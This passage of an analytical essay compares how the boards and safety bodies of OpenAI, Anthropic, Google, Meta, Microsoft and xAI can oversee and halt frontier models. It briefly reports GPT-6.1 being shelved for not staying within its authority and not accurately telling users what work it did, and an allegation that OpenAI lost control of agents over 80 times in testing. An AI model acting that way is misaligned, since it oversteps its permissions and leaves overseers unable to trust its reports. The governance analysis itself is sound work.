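OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations under the *Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. The SSC oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) described a similar process in an update on its voluntary commitments. The leaders therefore decide first, and the committee can step in afterwards if it learns of the decision.

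OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access. In the next stage, employees use it for practical work, and in the last, it goes to customers. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring at the beginning, when it knows least about how the model behaves. As the model gets more access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

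A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk of a particular activity. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that the company should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. These are presumably early versions of the full safety cases it hopes to write.

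Suppose OpenAI wants to continue a training run that has made a model much better at hacking. Its researchers would document what the model might do, how the sandbox and monitors would stop it, and their evidence for this. The SAG could challenge their argument and make a recommendation to the company's leaders. If the leaders approved the run, the SSC could still demand stronger safeguards, provided its approval right covers training.

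OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Five part-time directors can't read a safety case for every experiment, so some filter is sensible. But if managers choose what goes to the committee, the SSC may not see a case that worried somebody.

The committee has also had to rely on a *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI last updated in April 2025, before the restructuring. In it, OpenAI planned to add safeguards for "Critical" models before any model reached that level, but according to Not For Private Gain, the company declared Astra Critical without having done so. Two weeks before the declaration, OpenAI had promised to update the framework. It did list protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption, but the SSC had no standard written in advance for judging whether they were enough.

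California can penalise OpenAI for breaking a different framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code. It applies mainly to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases. Not For Private Gain notes that the new framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. The SSC can hold managers to the older, stricter framework, but they face less legal pressure to follow it.

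### Who held back Astra and GPT-6.1?

OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026, when it thought Astra might be approaching Critical, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The public evidence suggests management made these decisions, though it doesn't rule out a role for the committee.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and preventing it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at persisting. The CBS report doesn't mention the SSC. OpenAI's November account likewise attributed the training pauses and the shelving to the company.

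If the committee had forced any of these decisions, OpenAI would have had some reason to publicize it, since two attorneys general approved the restructuring partly because of the committee's powers. But Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's proceedings are confidential, so its absence from the announcements is only modest evidence that it stayed out of the decisions.

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays. That was almost three months before OpenAI first thought that Astra might be Critical, so the two requests must have concerned earlier decisions. No public record shows the committee formally delaying anything since.

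Decisions to resume a run would be more informative, because they give the committee something to refuse. Managers who pause a run have already done what a cautious director would want. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If the SSC's approval right covers training, its members should have had a say in the decision, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they did.

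Outsiders may learn more from a lawsuit that California Attorney General Bonta filed on 16 November against the Foundation as well as the company, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly described six incidents in September. The two figures may use different definitions, but anyone assessing the SSC would want to know which one its members had heard.

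OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI developer had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta disputes that last point. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI had agreed in the memorandum to give his office timely information about its operations. If his complaint is accurate, that promise has been little help when he needed information. The lawsuit could eventually force the Foundation to produce the SSC's minutes and briefing papers, unless the parties settle first.

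### The committee against the five tests

**Independent information.** The SSC has better sources than the outside directors had in 2023. Its members meet safety staff, and Transluce can take concerns directly to them. By Balesni's account, at least some employees can reach directors too, but his dismissal may discourage others from doing so, even if OpenAI had good reasons for it. Turnover also weakens the committee's sources. A previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

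Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public sign that the committee had hired any. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had no chief executive as of September.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". His testimony is less damning than critics suggest, because he was answering a question about safety research. But it is still a strange description of a charity whose most important remaining power is over the company's safety decisions.

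OpenAI's procedures bring major releases to the committee early enough to delay them. Whether the same is true of training and internal use depends largely on the word "may" and on a contract that no outsider has read.

**Expertise** is the SSC's strongest point, and Christiano adds to it. He and Kolter can question a test result on awkward technical points that most directors would miss. But they are short of time. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee deals with bioweapons, cyberattacks, stolen model weights and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health, which is a lot for part-time directors.

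Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the restructuring envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Bartlett is right about the power to halt a release, which is clear, but whether the committee can also stop a training run is open to interpretation.

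Weissman's claim was too strong even at the time, because the nonprofit's directors had dismissed the chief executive in 2023, though he returned within days. Kolter's testimony weakens the claim further. But neither example shows the committee refusing something that management badly wanted.

OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include when and how the SSC used its powers. OpenAI could give the dates on which the SSC asked for delays without naming the models or revealing any trade secret. Those dates would show whether the SSC had formally intervened during the summer of Astra and the Hugging Face attack.

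## Anthropic's board, founders and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no charity overseeing its directors. Instead, in 2023 it gave a special class of stock to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders who have no financial interest in the company and use the stock to elect directors.

### A stockholder with a public purpose

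Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors, as Anthropic noted when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public therefore has little power over directors who ignore its interests. To address this, Anthropic created the Trust as a stockholder with a duty to the company's public mission as well as its finances.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how the trust works. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the trust, so they know the documents well but are hardly neutral. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but this one exists to pursue the same purpose as the company. It has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

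The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information that is reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work whose burden would clearly outweigh its value to the Trust.

Anthropic had extreme events in mind for the Trust and didn't expect it to intervene in everyday business. The company gave the example of making sure that executives have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

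### Three years to a majority

At first the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to elect two and then three. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, examines the company's charter, which the writer had obtained from the state of Delaware. Under a definition quoted in the essay's comments, the Trust would gain the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

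A commenter noticed that Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made its determination that month, the Trust would have been entitled to a majority eight months later, by July 2025. But the eight months began only when the board made the determination, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had.

In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of its seven-member board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to verify this. He could identify three of the four Trust-appointed directors, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps. He first took the fourth to be Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. He later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder,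 in which case the Trust's majority depended on one of the people it was supposed to check.

Kreps left on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement, and the Trust was back to three directors out of six.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought a new arrangement for electing its board, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes from a September draft of the prospectus. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders and ordinary stockholders vote on the other three. Those three are Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; her brother Dario, the chief executive; and a director whom Anthropic had not yet named. Daniela Amodei therefore no longer counts towards the Trust's majority. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, calls one of the Trust's four seats "trickier" than the rest. Without it, the Trust would elect only three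 of the seven directors, so the terms of that seat are the first thing to check when assessing the Trust's power.

### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | The founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
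| T | The Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Class F is a single share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can outvote all other stockholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock in the prospectus that they can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

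The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Dario Amodei owns about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express lists nearly equal holdings for all seven founders, which suggests they own roughly 14% together. Issuing more Class A shares would reduce that percentage but not their 50.1% of the votes.

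A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. When only two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share starts to expire, and Class E expires with it. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so stockholders will need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

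### Blocking a release the founders want

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that its founders want to sell, but all four Trust-elected directors think it is too dangerous. Boards normally decide by majority, so the board would reject the release by four votes to three.

The trustees have no vote on the model and cannot dismiss Dario Amodei if he ignores the decision. According to NDTV Profit, they can act only through the directors they elect and remove. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he would keep his board seat because the founders' vote put him there. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, removed Altman from both positions in 2023.

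The founders could call a stockholder vote and win it, but this would not help them much. They could replace any of the three directors elected by general vote, but those directors already support the release. The founders couldn't use Class F to remove a director chosen by the Trust.

Persuading one of the four to change sides would be much easier and would give the founders a four-to-three win without any formal procedure. The trustees could replace that director afterwards, but the model might already be on sale by then.

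The founders could also threaten to resign, as Altman's supporters at OpenAI did in 2023. The founders would risk more, because those who quit can lose their vote in Founder LLC. If five left and nobody succeeded them, the Class F share would start to expire. But Anthropic's directors, like OpenAI's, would be unable to make researchers stay.

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic about the Trust's design, thought it could. Israel's answer was reasonable when the Trust elected one of five directors, but Hadfield's is better now that the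 Trust elects four of seven.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. The 2023 design already included a way to bypass the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers.

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority.
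3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and raised the required supermajority as the Trust gained power. Fortune (2026) described this route as a kill switch in investors' hands, in its coverage of a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI. The paper still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

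The old charter had another safeguard that Anthropic's announcement didn't mention. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Article IX required 75% of the board to approve any change to the Trust's terms in the charter. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so the founders' three directors would need the support of three of the Trust's four. Another clause, Article IV(D)(5)(a), seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the Trust at all while the Class T stock existed, although *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says this reading is probably mistaken.

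Those rules predate the listing, and Anthropic has since reorganised its stock, so the 75% requirement may have changed. If Anthropic counts votes on the Trust's powers in the same way as general votes, the new voting percentages mean that outside investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, so they could no longer use the kill switch on their own. The founders couldn't use it alone either, because their 50.1% is not a supermajority. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. Employees' Class E stock could supply some of them, which would fit Mowshowitz's conclusion.

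His claim is therefore plausible, but stockholders would probably have to "overrule" the board indirectly, because they don't normally vote on whether a company should release a particular product. They might vote to take away the Trust's right to elect directors, then elect new directors who would approve the release. That would probably take weeks, during which the board's refusal would stand. Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe Class E as voting only on limited matters, but don't list them. The Trust's security depends on what those matters are and how large a majority is required.

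Employees might not side with the founders. According to Mowshowitz, they receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most have the most votes. These employees may care more about the company's mission than their colleagues do, but they also chose to work for these founders. The OpenAI staff's petition for Altman's return had no legal force, whereas Anthropic employees who were similarly loyal could use their votes to support the founders.

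An override could also make the company more cautious, because the Trust's directors must consider stockholders' interests too and might one day want to release a model that the founders think is unsafe. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### What the filing settled

Before the listing, critics worried most about the unpublished Trust Agreement, which governs relations between the trustees and the company. Morley and colleagues mention that it allows Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the Trust's terms in court. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* argued that stockholders' real power over the trustees probably lay in this agreement. Someone independent later told the essay's writer that such enforcement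 clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. The writer reported this without having verified it, and still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement or let a trusted outsider read it.

The S-1 largely settles the essay's other main question, which was who controlled the voting stock. Google and Amazon have Class N shares, so they can't use their large investments to outvote the Trust on general matters. The founders have the largest block of votes. The 2024 critics were worried about investors and had less reason to expect this. Anthropic also warns that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

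Anthropic has planned for the Class T stock passing to someone who doesn't share its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That offers some protection, but the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

### The trustees and the safety committee

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's Foundation. He left the Trust in April 2024, four months after Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, did. When Kingston reviewed the Trust in 2026, he counted only three trustees. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on loss of control over AI.

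*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the Trust's members as of October. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank. Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology and uses AI in his own research, so he should be able to follow a technical dispute, though he is not an AI safety specialist.

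The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Even if this never affected Cuéllar's judgement, his move weakens the claim that trustees have nothing to gain from the company.

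The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies must persuade a regulator that a product is safe before they sell it, which is useful experience for someone assessing models. But he also runs Novartis, and neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. Unlike OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's would need independent technical advice to question a test result.

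The committee's charter matters at least as much as its membership. Two directors could prevent a mistake if the charter requires the committee's approval before the company uses a new model internally, but they would have to persuade the full board if it only entitles them to a briefing.

Anthropic has also used the Trust's power in a way that helps its founders. Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements to have independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. Only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees.

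### Notice, approval and the Responsible Scaling Policy

When the Trust appointed Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The Trust's formal rights to be told about such decisions are narrower than that description suggests. The 2023 design entitled it to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company. For example, the old charter required five days' notice of a transfer of stock with at least half of the votes.

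Letting staff use a new model is not clearly an action of that kind, and the board may never vote on it. Managers cleared Mythos for internal use, so the trustees probably would not have learned of it beforehand through a right to notice of board actions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, once committed the company to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. A director who wants a pause can no longer hold managers to a written promise and would instead need to persuade three colleagues.

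A group of critics that included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow objected to that change, among other things. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they supported a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which the Center for AI Safety published the day before the shares began trading. In a list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the framework gives directors no rule to enforce while a model is hidden.

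Dario Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biological questions and support for SB 53. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. But they depend on what executives think at the time, so they don't replace the lost commitment.

### The board against the five tests

Anthropic's board has the strongest power to stop a model. Four directors can block a training run or internal use as well as a release, without relying on an unpublished contract. However, OpenAI's directors have a stricter legal duty on safety questions.

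The trustees' right to request information is useful only if they know what to ask for. METR's access helps because its report included unreleased models, which any trustee or director could then have asked about. The employee reports that directors receive under SB 53 may help too. Neither arrangement guarantees that directors will hear about a model before staff start using it. The director who knows most about Anthropic's models is Dario Amodei, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to oversee.

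Evidence that the board has used its power is harder to find. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites the restricted release of Mythos and its decision not to build image and video generators. Both probably cost it money, but Anthropic presents them as company decisions, and neither is evidence that the Trust or the board changed a decision by managers. If an Anthropic director or trustee gave testimony like Kolter's, but with dates, it would reveal more about the board's independence than another clause in the charter would.

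## Boards at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Shareholders, rather than a charity or trust, elect the directors who oversee Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. At each company except Microsoft, one or two founders hold most of the votes. Managers make most of the decisions about particular models.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google came closest to a structure like OpenAI's. It bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more independence. One of their proposals was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

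Google was paying for DeepMind's research, so it had an obvious reason to refuse it independence. Independence might also have meant less than it seemed, since DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

### Who approves a Google model

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, but it doesn't approve models.

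Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Once a model reaches one, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before Google releases it, but Google DeepMind doesn't name that body. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) gave examples: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. These are management bodies, and Alphabet's chief legal officer co-chairs the last of them. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly calls the new governance section, which is one short paragraph, "thin".

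Suppose Google trains a model that is extremely good at hacking and lets staff use it without releasing it. The framework requires a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so a model used only internally has no fixed deadline for one, although Google says it also assesses risk during development. If tests showed the model had reached the hacking threshold, Google would have to protect the weights adequately. But it would not need the governance function's approval for internal use, because safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases.

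The rules are stricter for models that could speed up AI research or evade human oversight. Google must judge the risk acceptable before any "high-risk" internal deployment of a model that has reached the relevant level. But a model reaches the first research threshold only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, and by then staff have been using it for some time. Google sets earlier alert thresholds, but only Google has the evidence needed to decide whether a model has passed them.

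### What Alphabet's directors can find out

Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement*. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once that year and must now meet at least four times a year. The committee's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, allows it to investigate with "full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees" and to hire its own advisers. On paper, the committee has better access to information than the chair of OpenAI's safety committee does.

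It is less clear that the committee would use those rights to ask about a new model. The charter doesn't mention AI, and it excludes risks that the full board oversees directly. Alphabet told shareholders that the full board oversees AI risk and that the committee helps "as needed". The committee and the rest of the board could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with a model.

The committee has the same three members as the Audit Committee, which met 13 times in 2025. A commentator in Bloomberg Law argues from experience that a separate risk committee helps because risk no longer competes with finance for attention. That benefit is smaller when the same three people handle both.

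Alphabet's board has plenty of technical knowledge. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, uses AI to design enzymes. But the directors closest to Google's AI work are probably the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, none of whom is independent.

To make responsibility clearer, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors proposed that Alphabet write AI oversight, with a focus on human rights, into its Audit Committee's charter. Alphabet's reply explained how the board and three committees divide this work. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, noted that this was the company's first such explanation since it changed the Audit Committee's mandate. The proposal won 3.73% of the vote.

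Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so together they can defeat any proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that the proposal on AI oversight would have failed even without the founders' class of shares, which carry ten votes each, with only 11.5% support. On the same assumptions, about 96% of the remaining votes backed a proposal for one vote per share, which lost with 31% overall. So outside shareholders strongly object to the founders' control, but most don't regard the oversight of AI as a reason to vote against the board.

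### Meta's founder

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and has roughly 60% of the shareholder votes, so he can elect or remove directors without anyone else's support. Under the framework Meta published in 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a frontier model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay suggests that Meta's managers will sometimes hold a model back, but there is no public sign that directors took part in the decision. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta's restraint as sufficient.

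If Zuckerberg wanted to release a model and Meta's other directors objected, they could outvote him at a board meeting, but he could then replace them. Regulators have limited this power once, in 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case with Meta and required an independent privacy committee whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own. Meta has no comparable committee for frontier models.

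### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. The Decoder reported that this status required a public report and a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI over OpenAI's public purpose.

In February 2026 xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's parent company at the time as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. SpaceX's board is now the top-level board. Echo Wang of Reuters reported in April that after SpaceX's stock market listing, Musk would chair the nine-member board and serve as chief executive and chief technical officer.

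Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the company's May filing. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of the Class B shares. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, warns that he can control the election of every director. SpaceX's board therefore could not dismiss Musk without his agreement, unlike OpenAI's board, which removed Altman for four days.

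An AI developer can also be harder to assess from outside when it is part of a larger company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which represents union-linked pension funds. Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a wave of departures, and SpaceX left this out of its filing. The post was public, so SpaceX hadn't hidden the rebuilding, but an outsider who relied on the prospectus to judge xAI's progress would have missed Musk's assessment.

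### Microsoft's internal review

Microsoft has one class of shares and no controlling shareholder, so of the four boards, its board is the least dependent on one person. Under its 2025 framework, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether a model with dangerous capabilities can go ahead. The investors behind the Alphabet proposal cited Microsoft as a company with a board committee responsible for overseeing AI. Such a committee can question the executives' decisions, but that is different from approving each model.

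Internal review failed at least once, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board had approved the model. Microsoft also did not sign the White House Accord, which calls for a board committee.

### The panel on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft is also OpenAI's partner. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. This unusual requirement was in their contract for six months.

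Willison quotes a term that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified OpenAI's declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. The panel kept either company from deciding alone.

The panel could have been valuable to outsiders because its members would presumably have needed to examine OpenAI's strongest model, released or not. But only a declaration from OpenAI could start the process, so a company that wanted to hide a breakthrough could have avoided the review by not making one.

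The clause no longer seems to apply. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but new terms followed on 27 April. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that OpenAI will make capped payments to Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison, who has followed the clause through its different versions, also concludes that it is gone. Because the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's progress, neither company has much reason to convene a panel.

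### The four boards against the five tests

| Test | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Strong rights on paper, use not public | Not public for AI models | Board committee, its sources not public | Not public |
| Arrives before the decision | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Expertise | Strong, but the closest to AI are insiders | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, apart from Musk |
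| Power to stop a model | Yes, if Page and Brin accept it | Yes, if Zuckerberg accepts it | Yes | Yes, if Musk accepts it |
| Has used that power | No known case | No known case | No known case | No known case |

The second row matters most for hidden progress. OpenAI's procedures at least bring major releases to a committee of directors beforehand. None of these four companies has publicly promised to tell its directors about a model before staff start using it.

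### Are a listed company's ordinary duties enough?

Defenders of ordinary corporate boards can point out that a board doesn't need a special charter to question managers, hire experts or stop a project. Listed companies also face securities law, auditors and shareholder lawsuits. Reuters reported in 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to create a risk committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust record. Large companies can also afford to wait. Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025, so it could shelve a model at much less risk than OpenAI, which was losing money.

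OpenAI's experience also suggests that an elaborate structure guarantees little, since its nonprofit's outside directors still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

Directors of an ordinary company can protect the public when doing so also serves shareholders in the long run, but unlike directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, they have no separate duty to protect it. Shareholders usually sue after the damage is done. They sue over their own losses, so they would have little to claim if a hidden model harmed people outside the company without affecting the share price.

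The size of these companies makes this worse, because an incident that could dominate Anthropic's prospectus might be too small for Alphabet, with $403 billion in revenue, to mention to its investors. Alphabet's directors also have search, advertising, cloud computing and several antitrust cases to discuss at their eight meetings. The Delaware decisions on directors' duty to monitor don't govern every developer, since Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas.

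Directors' ordinary duties are probably enough to get them information if they want it, at least at Alphabet, where the risk committee could ask for a list of every model in internal use. These duties are much weaker against a founder who disagrees with the board. A determined majority of Microsoft's directors could stop a model and remain in office afterwards, but directors at Meta and SpaceX would need the consent of the founder whose decision they opposed.
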